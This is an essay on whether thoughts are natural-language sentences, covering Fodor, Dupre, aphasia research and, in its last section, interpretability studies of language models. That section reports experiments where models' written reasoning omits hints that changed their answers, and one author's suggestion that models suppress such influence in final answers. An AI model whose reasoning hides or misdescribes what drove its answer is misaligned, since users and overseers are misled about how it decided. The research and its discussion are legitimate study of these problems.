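If Anna's thought about the book has a part that her sentence lacks, her thought can't be that sentence. Philosophers therefore also use Fodor's argument to show that people don't think in the languages they speak. Fodor had held this view since 1975.

On the opposing view, thoughts are sentences of a natural language, though not sentences that anyone can hear. Dupre calls this the Identification Hypothesis. He limits it to complete thoughts, such as beliefs, that a person can combine with other thoughts in reasoning, so it doesn't cover the mental representations involved in seeing a table or walking round it. He compares it to the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge. Thinking and using language seem to be two abilities, but on this hypothesis both depend on one system in the mind.

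Chomsky has come close to this view without always endorsing it. In 2007 he wrote that the arguments for a separate language of thought "do not seem to be compelling". In a 2015 book he called language "essentially an instrument of thought" but did not say that the two are identical. Hinzen goes further. He rejects the picture, which he associates with Chomsky, of grammar as a formal system that passes its results to a separate system of thought. He holds that grammar produces the human kind of thought, which wouldn't exist without it, and that the concept of a dog is the word "dog" with its meaning but without its sound.

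### Public language and I-language

The hypothesis is hard to believe if "language" means a public language such as English, as people ordinarily think of it. English speakers share their language, learn it from one another and know it more or less well, and its conventions pair sounds with meanings. Thoughts are private, and Fodor argued that nobody could learn the language of thought as people learn English. He took learning to consist in forming and testing hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that sentences in one's language can omit the subject. A child needs some language in which to state the hypothesis, and if she had to learn that language too, she would need yet another language to learn it.

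An I-language is the system in one person's mind that builds linguistic structures. It is as private as her thoughts, because other people hear only the sounds she makes. Two people whose minds build these structures by different procedures might still agree about what every English sentence means. They would then share a public language but have different kinds of I-language.

Speakers of different public languages may also have the same kind of I-language, though this is more controversial. English speakers put "what" at the beginning of "What did Harry buy?", whereas Mandarin speakers leave the corresponding word after the verb, as in "Harry bought what?" On one analysis, the underlying structure has "what" in both places in both languages, and speakers differ only in which copy they pronounce. If all differences in grammar were like this, children would have to learn only words and how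 to pronounce structures. The structures themselves could be innate, as Fodor thought the language of thought must be.

Dupre stresses that this is tentative, and that linguists more commonly hold that languages differ in grammar itself. If they do, he could adopt the weaker hypothesis that every thought needs some sentence, but the same thought can occur in sentences with slightly different structures.

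### Ambiguity, ellipsis and "he"

Dupre considers four sentences that seem to convey less than the thoughts behind them. One is "She put the keys in the basket on the floor", which can mean either that the keys started in the basket and ended up on the floor, or that the basket was on the floor and the keys went into it. The speaker has only one of these in mind. Dupre replies that the I-language builds a different structure for each meaning. In the first, "in the basket" describes the keys, and in the second, "on the floor" describes the basket. The two structures sound the same, so the ambiguity arises only in pronunciation, and few linguists would dispute this account.

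In "She loved him, and he her", the second clause has no verb, but the thought it expresses isn't missing one. Dupre answers that the sentence's structure contains "loved" twice and the speaker doesn't pronounce the second one. On this view, "She loved him, and he loved her" is another way to pronounce the same expression. This explains why the missing verb has to match one the speaker has used, so that "he her" can't mean that he despised her. Most generative linguists accept this theory of ellipsis. But if Dalrymple is right that hearers look for a property rather than silent words, the structure may be missing the verb too.

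"The dictator's behavior was sanctioned by the government" can mean that the government approved of the behavior or that it punished the dictator for it. According to Dupre, "sanction" is two words that sound alike, and speakers store each with its own meaning. We count them as one word because we go by sound, but we don't have to do so in a theory of the mind. This seems right, and most theories of vocabulary treat such words the same way.

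These three replies succeed, but they don't deal with Fodor's hard cases. "It is raining" doesn't have one structure when said about London and another when said about Paris, and nobody thinks that English has a separate verb "rain" for each city. For this case, Dupre refers to Hinzen's reply that nothing is missing. The Identification Hypothesis alone doesn't determine whether the thought contains an element for the place. If a thought is an I-language sentence, the two must have the same constituents, but both might contain an unpronounced element for the place, as Stanley holds, or neither might.

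Dupre's fourth sentence, "He stole them from her", needs a different reply. Thinking this about John is different from thinking it about Bill, but English uses the same word "he" for both. Dupre therefore distinguishes types from tokens. The word "he" is a single type, and each use of it in building a sentence is a new token. A particular sentence's meaning depends on its tokens' meanings, so one token of "he" can stand for John and another for Bill. The hypothesis then has to be that each thought a person has at a particular time is identical with a particular sentence token in her mind at that time. Dupre applies the same idea to "chicken", which means a bird in "feed the chicken lamb" and a kind of meat in "feed the lamb chicken".

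This probably doesn't explain the difference between the two thoughts. The discovery about lightning was informative because all lightning is the same kind of physical event, and the nature of that event explains the flash and the thunder. We would have learned much less if we had found only that each flash is some physical event or other. Likewise, if we know only that each thought is some token sentence, we don't know why one token is about John and the other about Bill, since both have the same words and grammar. The reason might be that the thinker is looking at John when she has the first thought, but that would explain the difference just as well if she were thinking in Mentalese, with a mental word that worked like "he".

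Suppose Anna is watching two men and thinks "He is armed" about one and "He is not armed" about the other. She isn't contradicting herself, and she won't reason as though she were. Dupre assumes, as Fodor does, that reasoning depends on the structure of mental representations. On that assumption, the form of Anna's thoughts must distinguish the two men. Linguists often mark this distinction with subscripts, as in "he₁" and "he₂". If Anna's I-language contains something like these subscripts, they explain the difference, and token identity doesn't. If not, her thoughts have a feature that her I-language sentences lack.

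Like Kaplan's distinction, token identity doesn't help with the rain example, because the sentence contains no token that could stand for London unless it has a silent part.

### Two words for Paderewski

Fodor describes a man who has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician without realising they are the same person. The man has two ways of thinking of Paderewski, but English has only one name for him, so Fodor concluded that the man isn't thinking in English. Dupre replies, as with "sanction", that the man has two words that sound alike and happen to refer to the same person. This is plausible for an I-language, since one man's mental vocabulary may have two entries where his neighbours' have one. It also explains why "Paderewski is Paderewski" could be news to him.

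However, the comparison with "sanction" isn't exact. A hearer who takes "sanction" in the wrong sense has misunderstood the speaker. Suppose Anna, who knows there is only one Paderewski, tells the man, "Paderewski is in town." He has to use one of his two words to understand her, but neither is the word she meant, because she has only one. The only reason to give him two words is that he thinks of Paderewski in two ways. If that is reason enough, the I-language will always have as many words as a person's thoughts require, and no case of this kind could count for or against the hypothesis.

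It also becomes hard to see what Fodor and Dupre disagree about. Fodor says that the man has two names in Mentalese, and Dupre says that he has two in his I-language. Similarly, Fodor took logical form to be a level of Mentalese, whereas linguists take it to be a level of English. Dupre insists that the disagreement is a factual one about how many systems the mind contains. To show that there is only one, he needs evidence that thought follows rules that come from grammar.

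### Breaking and making

Dupre finds some evidence of this kind in an example from Collins. Linguists put an asterisk before a sentence that speakers reject:

- Anton broke the bed.
- The bed broke.
- Anton made the bed.
- *The bed made.

On the grammatical explanation, "break" requires a phrase for the thing that breaks but not for whoever breaks it, so "the bed" can be the subject when nobody is mentioned, as in "The bed broke". "Make" requires both phrases. In "The bed made", "the bed" would have to stand for both the thing made and its maker, and a principle of grammar allows each phrase only one such role.

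Dupre thinks that "The bed made" is worse than bad English. People understand "The child seems sleeping", although it is ungrammatical, but "The bed made" doesn't seem to give them a complete thought. They can't tell whether somebody made the bed or the bed made itself. If people thought in a separate Mentalese, there could be a complete thought here that English didn't let them express. According to the Identification Hypothesis, there is no such thought because English has no such sentence.

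A rival explanation is that the grammar may produce "The bed made", but the concept of making prevents people from interpreting it. An old rope can break with nobody near it, whereas a bed needs someone to make it. Dupre replies that we understand both breaking and making to require some outside force, so the concepts give us no reason to treat the two verbs differently. He also cites an Italian particle that seems to occur only with verbs like "break", which suggests that the difference is grammatical.

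Dupre's answer is partly convincing. The wind can make a pattern in the sand without anyone's help, yet "A pattern made" is as unacceptable as "The bed made". But the Italian evidence shows only that grammar reflects a difference between the verbs, and that difference could still come from their meanings.

The inference from grammar to the limits of thought is weaker. Anyone can think that somebody made the bed, or that the bed made itself, and English has a grammatical sentence for each thought. People can't tell which of the two "The bed made" is supposed to express, and Fodor could agree that it expresses neither. To show that grammar limits thought, Dupre would need a combination of concepts that nobody can think *because* no sentence expresses it, and it is hard to see how anyone could describe such a combination in words.

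### Sentences that people understand but grammar doesn't build

Dupre also raises a new problem for the hypothesis. He calls a sentence grammatical, roughly, if the I-language can build it, and acceptable if speakers find it natural. As linguists have made their theories of grammar simpler and stricter, they have had to classify more acceptable sentences as ungrammatical. If people understand a sentence that the I-language can't build, they seem to have a thought that is not an I-language sentence.

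Simple mistakes such as "They is happy" are probably harmless, because hearers can repair them. If hearers always had to repair a sentence before they could understand it, that would even support the hypothesis, because on Fodor's view they might go straight from the faulty English to Mentalese.

"Ivan sneezed his tooth across the table" is harder to explain. "Sneeze" doesn't normally take an object, and nobody would say "Ivan sneezed Siobhan", but everyone understands that the sneeze sent the tooth across the table. "Siobhan danced the night away" is similar.

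Dupre's most difficult example is "This is the department which employs a teacher who speaks every language." The obvious reading is that one teacher speaks them all. Dupre also hears a weaker reading, on which every language is spoken by some teacher in the department, and an informal poll supported him. On a standard theory, the weaker reading requires "every language" to move out of the relative clause "who speaks every language" in logical form. But phrases can't normally move out of a relative clause, which is why "Which language did the department employ a teacher who speaks?" is ungrammatical.

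One of the four strategies Dupre describes for dealing with such cases is to treat the odd sentence as an unusual pronunciation of a normal structure. The sentence about Ivan could have the structure of "Ivan sneezed and thereby caused his tooth to move across the table". English speakers might leave the part that means *cause* silent, though some languages pronounce it. In Japanese, for example, the verb for going up is "agaru" and the verb for raising something is "ageru".

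Another strategy extends the idea of repair. Hearers might start with a frame that fits "Ivan pushed his tooth across the table" and replace "pushed" with "sneezed". But this strategy overgenerates, because a similar repair should also make "Siobhan danced happily the night away" acceptable, and speakers reject that sentence even though they can see what it would mean. The repair seems to work for a single verb but not for a longer verb phrase, and Dupre says this difference also needs explaining.

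A defender could also accept that people understand some sentences without building a grammatical structure, but say that they use a different kind of mental representation, such as an image or a map. This reply would save the hypothesis only if such cases were rare. Otherwise "thought" would come to mean whatever the I-language produces. The reply is also unlikely to work for the department example, because images and maps are bad at representing *every* and *a*.

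The last strategy distinguishes sentences that the I-language builds but marks as defective from sentences that it can't build at all. "It seems the child to be sleeping" could be of the first kind, which would explain why people know what it means. "What did Rahim believe the claim that he read?" could be of the second kind, and most people can't understand it. This distinction fits the hypothesis well, but it makes the department sentence a bigger problem, because the rule against moving "every language" is the kind that stops the I-language from building a structure at all.

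Relaxing that rule would create another difficulty. "It was a man who told me that every philosopher loves Frege" can't mean that, for each philosopher, some man or other told me that this philosopher loves Frege. A repair that allowed the weaker reading of the department sentence would have to exclude this one. Dupre leaves the case unresolved, though he admits that the reading is marginal and may not support much of an argument.

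These examples don't quite show that some thoughts have no grammatical sentence to express them. "For every language, the department employs a teacher who speaks it" is grammatical and expresses the weaker reading. We still need to explain how hearers get that reading from Dupre's sentence, and why they can't get the corresponding reading from the sentence about Frege. Fodor would have to explain this too, since it doesn't follow from anything about Mentalese. The problem also depends on the theory that scope requires movement. A linguist who does without silent elements, such as Jacobson, may not need to move "every language".

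### Thought after damage to language

Some people with aphasia have trouble with grammar but still know what words mean. They can understand "The apple that the boy is eating is red", because apples don't eat boys, but not "The cat that the dog is biting is black", where only the grammar shows which animal is biting. It looks as though they can grasp a complex thought without building the corresponding grammatical structure. Dupre replies that the damage may affect only the connection between sounds and structures, and leave intact the system that builds structures and therefore thoughts. Some patients have trouble only with speaking or only with understanding, whereas damage to that system should affect both.

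Later research makes this reply harder to defend. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review studies of the language network, a set of connected areas in the left hemisphere. The network responds to speech, writing and sign language, is active in understanding and producing language, and is sensitive to word meanings and sentence structure. Fedorenko and her colleagues take it to be what Chomsky and two colleagues called the faculty of language in the narrow sense, an abstract system separate from hearing and articulation. They also report that patients with severe impairments of vocabulary and grammar can do arithmetic, reason about causes and work out what other people believe.

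Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought*, studied logical reasoning with brain imaging and with patients. The imaging involved 29 healthy adults, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*. In one task, participants worked out the rule that turns the list 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and in a control condition they only applied a rule they already knew. In another, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. The first premise might be that if the block is large, it isn't yellow. In an easy argument, the second premise was that the block is large and the conclusion was that it isn't yellow. In a harder one, the second premise was that the block is yellow and the conclusion was that it isn't large. In the third task, they looked for the odd one out among four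 geometric patterns.

| Comparison | Extra response in the language network (% signal change) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences over lists of made-up words | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Working out a rule over applying one | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard over easy arguments about blocks | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard over easy patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The result for the blocks is weaker evidence against the Identification Hypothesis than it looks. The network responded strongly to both the easy and the hard arguments, because participants had to read them. If people reason by producing sentences, both kinds of argument may require much the same sentences, and comparing the two would not show the network's response to those sentences. The other tasks avoid this problem. The network stayed close to its resting level while participants looked for the odd pattern, and it responded no more to working out a rule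 than to reading made-up words.

The two patients, S.A. and G.S., had extensive damage to the language areas. They did no better than chance on several grammar tests, and had great difficulty with sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin", where either could have splashed the other. Yet S.A. worked out 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. 39 of 40, similar to healthy people. On a standard pattern test, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, or 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. Since their grammar was impaired in both speaking and understanding, Dupre's reason for placing the damage outside the central system doesn't apply to them. Even one clear case of reasoning without language would refute the claim that all reasoning requires it.

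Hinzen can say that aphasia impairs only the expression of thought. Wolfsdorf explains that Hinzen looks for evidence in autism and schizophrenia, where his theory predicts that disordered thought will come with disordered grammar. A defender could therefore suppose that the I-language lies outside the network damaged in aphasia, and that this network only turns the I-language's structures into words. But if one system handles both thought and language, the areas active in reasoning should also respond when people understand sentences. Working out rules and comparing patterns mainly engaged the multiple demand network, a set of brain areas that, Fedorenko and colleagues report, does not respond to language.

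In *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025) look for what reasoning and language have in common by comparing how native signers of Japanese Sign Language solve picture quizzes and follow signed stories. They believe that language is essential to conscious thinking, but acknowledge that there is little neuroscientific evidence for this.

Watumull (2024) rejects the whole approach in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*. He takes language to be a mathematical function in the mind that creates thoughts, only a few of which people say aloud, and he doubts that we can infer what this function does from where the brain is active. That doubt is reasonable, since activity alone doesn't show what an area contributes, but it doesn't apply to the evidence from S.A. and G.S., which is based on what they can still do. He also complains that Fedorenko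 and colleagues don't define "language" or "thought". This isn't quite fair, because they do describe thought as knowledge of the world and reasoning with that knowledge.

This research is relevant to whether thoughts are sentences, but it has little bearing on whether thoughts have constituents that sentences lack. Two different representations can match part for part, as a sentence and its word-for-word translation do. Kean and colleagues suggest that reasoning may be separate from language because sentences are ambiguous and leave hearers to fill things in. This is close to Fodor's premise 3, but they offer it only as a possible explanation and don't test it.

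*Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* comes a little closer to testing Fodor's claim, because its participants read pairs of sentences and had to supply a causal connection that some pairs suggested but didn't state. The language network responded less to these pairs than to unconnected ones, so the study concludes that other systems probably help readers make the connection. This fits free enrichment, but readers may be drawing a conclusion from what the sentences say rather than completing what they say. To test Fodor's claim about the rain, researchers would have to find out whether someone who says "It is raining" represents London at that moment, and compare speakers who need to distinguish London from Paris with speakers who don't.

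## Whether a language model's words express its internal states

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. The activations at any point make up the model's internal state. Researchers can read these numbers, alter them and let the program continue. This is close to an experiment that nobody can yet do on a person, which is to replace London with Paris in a speaker's thought as she says "It is raining" and see what else changes.

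No known published work applies Fodor's 2001 argument to language models. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have instead taken up the 1988 argument he made with Pylyshyn. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) ask whether neural networks can combine familiar parts in new ways without being built to manipulate symbols, and *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) starts from the same argument. Millière (2026) surveys disputes about whether models have compositional abilities, meaning and representations. The comparison with inexplicit sentences below applies Fodor's distinctions to models and does not come from a published source.

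### Three ways for words to fall short

Researchers call a model's written reasoning "faithful" if it gives the factors that influenced the answer. People also use the word more loosely, and it can then mean any of three relations between words and internal states. Suppose Anna, who is in London, asks a model with access to a forecast what the weather is like.

- **The words leave out part of the state.** The model represents rain in London and writes "It is raining."
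- **The words leave out a cause of the answer.** Anna has mentioned that her father is sure it's raining. The model gives its answer because of this remark, but writes "The pressure is low and the cloud is thick. It is raining."
- **The words misdescribe the state.** The model represents rain in Paris and writes "It is raining in London."

Only the case where the words leave out part of the model's internal state is like Fodor's. The omission doesn't mislead Anna, because she knows which city she asked about. It could mislead someone who read the answer without knowing her question, but adding "in London" would prevent this.

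Anna's father, by contrast, isn't part of what the model's answer is about. If a person believes that it's raining because her father told her so, her thought is about the rain, and "It is raining" may express all of it. But leaving out the father still matters, because Anna will think that the forecast has confirmed what he said, when the model has only repeated it. She will trust the answer too much, even if it is true.

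A misdescription is also worse because Anna can't correct it by working out what the model left unsaid. Asking for more detail may not help, since that detail may be false too. The last two faults can occur together. If the model writes "I worked this out from the pressure", it leaves out the father's remark and misdescribes how it reached the answer.

### Finding London in the activations

Suppose a researcher collects activations from a thousand conversations, half about London and half about Paris, in which a model writes "It is raining". She trains a classifier, often called a probe, to identify the city from the activations, and it gets 95% of new conversations right. When it returns "London", she may be tempted to conclude that the model's state has a constituent for London, which its sentence leaves out.

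A classifier's success in detecting "London" in a model's internal state doesn't show that the state has a part standing for London. People asking about London may write "colour" or mention pounds, and the classifier may have learned to recognise traces of these words. Even if it has detected the city itself, the information may be left over from the question and have no further effect. A probe can recover information that a model encodes but doesn't use, as Gurnee and colleagues point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Or the model may use the information only to choose British spellings. "London" is the researcher's description of the information in the state, and a representation needn't have a part for everything in its content.

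Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that theories of representation usually appeal to information, use, or both. A state represents London on an information theory if it correlates with London under the right conditions, and on a use theory if it leads to further processing and behaviour directed at London. The classifier provides evidence only about information, so the researcher has to change the activations to learn about use.

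Chalmers describes an experiment of this kind with the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the game, then trained probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they altered the activations so that a probe read a square's tile as white instead of black, the network made moves better suited to a white tile there.

The researcher can do the same with the rain. If *h* stands for the activations while the model writes "It is raining", she can replace them with

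h′ = h − a·v(London) + a·v(Paris),

where each *v* is the pattern that her classifier associates with a city, and *a* is the strength of the London pattern in *h*. She then asks further questions, such as which river the rain is falling on and what language most people under the umbrellas speak.

| What the swap changes | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Only spellings or currencies | The classifier picked up how people in each city write |
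| The river and the language, but also the answer to "Which city do I live in?" | The pattern stands for London, but perhaps not for London as the place of the rain |
| The river and the language, but not where Anna lives | The pattern stands for London as the place of the rain |
| Nothing | The model doesn't use the pattern, or it gets the city again from Anna's question |

The last row is ambiguous because a language model can draw on its activations for any earlier part of the text. To rule this out, the researcher would also have to alter the activations for Anna's question. Like Perry's Z-landers, a model that only ever reported the weather at one station in London might have no such pattern.

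A single changed answer would also be weak evidence. Chalmers describes a model that researchers altered so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Fodor's constituents can occur in many thoughts, so the pattern for London should affect many answers.

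### Representations that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues carried out swaps like these, mostly on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for representations that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the question of how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

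Here h(ℓ, t) denotes the activations in layer ℓ at position t in the text, and h(final, t′) denotes the activations in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average covers a thousand prompts, so it reflects the model's general tendency to produce a word rather than the word's role in one particular text. Multiplying a set of activations by J_ℓ and then applying the model's procedure for scoring words gives a ranked list of the words those activations tend to produce.

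For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is the kind of evidence the London example requires, because swapping the pattern changed the answer as changing the animal would.

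To test whether such patterns have a special role, the researchers used another method to build representations of unspoken steps like this one, then divided each into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, or in 6% when they also held the readable part fixed. In another test, they told the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the readable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Yet the readable part was only a small fraction of each representation (typically 6–7% of its variance in the naming test).

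So most of what a model represents isn't in the form from which it produces reports. The closest parallel to the rain is an experiment with eight prose passages, each in a language that the passage never names. With a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task, and the researchers replaced its pattern with the one for "French":

- Asked what language the passage was in, the model changed its answer from Spanish to French.
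- Asked for a famous author in that language, it changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo.
- Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.
- Asked whether the passage switched languages partway through, it still answered correctly that it did.

The readable pattern for the language was therefore present in all four tasks but affected the answers in only two. This also limits what the researcher in the London example could learn from her further questions. If the answer about the river changed, she would know that the model could use the London pattern in later answers, but not that the pattern had helped produce "It is raining". This wouldn't trouble Fodor much, because Anna would utter the same three words whether her thought was about London or Paris, so the difference between the two thoughts has to be in what she goes on to infer.

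A second experiment used the length of a line of text. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing any counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The results were similar across eleven passages.

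The line's length affects what the model writes, but the model doesn't represent it in a form it can put into words until a question calls for it. This case differs slightly from Z-land because the model does represent the length somewhere in its activations. This suggests that asking whether the length is "in" the state is too simple, since the length can be available for one purpose and unavailable for another. Fodor, however, expected a constituent to be available to reasoning wherever the thought occurs.

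The lens returns only single words or pieces of words and doesn't show how the model combines them. A list containing "rain", "London" and "Paris" could come from a state that represents rain in London, rain in Paris or rain in both. The same difficulty arose for the idea that a belief is just a set of features. Anthropic was also studying its own models. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses from invited experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

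### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

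Young (2026), who reports these figures in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with twelve models whose weights are public. He gave each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints given in words (the sixth only reordered the options). Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning relied on the hint.

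| Hint | Influenced answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader standard, and that the developer may have updated the model in the meantime.

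The choice of judge makes a large difference. When Young instead searched for key phrases and had three other models vote on unclear cases, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. This is probably partly because the search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on him. The test may also wrongly count some answers as influenced by the hint, since any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer, and the new answer may happen to be the suggested one.

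These experiments concern causes that a model's words leave out, so they aren't evidence for anything like Fodor's premise 3. If a model picks option B because of the professor, its state may represent only that B is correct, and "The answer is B" would then express all of that state. Leaving out the professor's influence still does harm, because a reader who sees a page of chemistry will think the chemistry supports the answer. If the model adds that it chose B *because* of the chemistry, it also misdescribes how it reached the answer.

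Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers that users see. By a rough count of keywords, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answers did so in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks this suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. There could be another explanation, since a short answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning behind it, as Anna leaves out most of what she knows about the book. But Anna leaves out what Ben can work out for himself, whereas a user who sees only "B" cannot tell that a hint was involved. Developers generally regard written reasoning as useful for monitoring a model, but not as a complete account of how it reaches its answers.

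### Reports on injected concepts

Misdescription is harder to test for, because a researcher has to know what the state is before she can say that the words get it wrong. One solution is to put something known into the state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and asked what the model noticed. Some models sometimes reported the addition and named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but the ability was "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

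Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They told each model that they could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Without an injection, neither model reported a thought in any trial (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). With an injection, Qwen reported one in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%.

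The wrong answers had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without reliable access to what it is. If so, "I detect a thought about apples" correctly reports a disturbance but misdescribes it.

Even Qwen's "yes" is uncertain evidence that it detected an injection, because at many layers it was just as likely to say that *another* model had received one. At one of the layers where this problem was small, it still said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald think a real effect remains, because Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than this at such layers.

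Gurnee and colleagues obtained better reports by injecting patterns they had identified with their lens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the injected concept in most trials. For example, it reported lightning when they injected "lightning" while it was reading the question. When they injected nothing but made the model begin by claiming to have detected a thought, it usually answered "elephant", which had already appeared in the lens while the model read the question. An apparently random guess may therefore express something in the model's state, though not what the question was about. Lederman and Mahowald looked for a similar explanation of Qwen's "apple" answers but found no unusual readiness to produce the word before an injection.

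*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) raises the further question of whether such reports should be called "introspection", since people usually take introspection to give access to conscious states. A report can be right or wrong about a model's activations whether or not it counts as introspection.

### Whether the states are thoughts

Fodor's argument is about thoughts, but a pattern for London is at most a concept. Chalmers distinguishes concepts from propositions and from attitudes to propositions, such as belief and desire. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it may be representing that one should kill humans or that one shouldn't. Even if we know which proposition it represents, we still need to know whether that proposition is a goal, a belief or only a supposition. A model that writes "It is raining" might represent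 rain in London as a fact, as part of a story or as something that Anna believes.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions by looking at their internal representations and dispositions to act. Chalmers proposes avoiding part of this question by speaking of "generalized propositional attitudes", which include any state that represents the world or sets a goal for it, whether or not the system has a mind. Even a thermostat has them, because it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature.

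This makes it easier to ask whether a model's words match its states, but it doesn't show that those states have the sentence-like parts Fodor's argument requires. Chalmers's category includes states that work like maps, which can be accurate or inaccurate without having parts arranged like those of a sentence. A model could represent the weather over southern England in this way and write "It is raining." The sentence would convey less than the state does, but the state need not have a separate constituent for London that the sentence omits.

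Some evidence suggests that models use representations independent of the language they write in. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers before the model answered in Chinese. Replacing the patterns for these words with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The model's state was therefore not just a silent version of its Chinese answer. This doesn't show that the model was thinking in English, because the lens can label a pattern only with words from the model's vocabulary. The patterns may also be less independent of language than Mentalese is supposed to be. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model's most widely usable representations line up with words because all a model can do is produce words.

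Finding constituents in Fodor's sense would require evidence of structure as well as concepts. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues that comes closer to providing this. They trained one probe to find people's names in a model's activations and another to find countries. A third matched names to countries, using the fact that patterns for things that belong together have matching values in one part of the activations. From a short text about several people, the probes could recover that Greg lives in Italy, not just that the text mentions both. The method works only for kinds of fact chosen in advance, but it could be adapted to facts about the weather. The probes would then have to show that the model had connected London with the rain, and not just with Anna.
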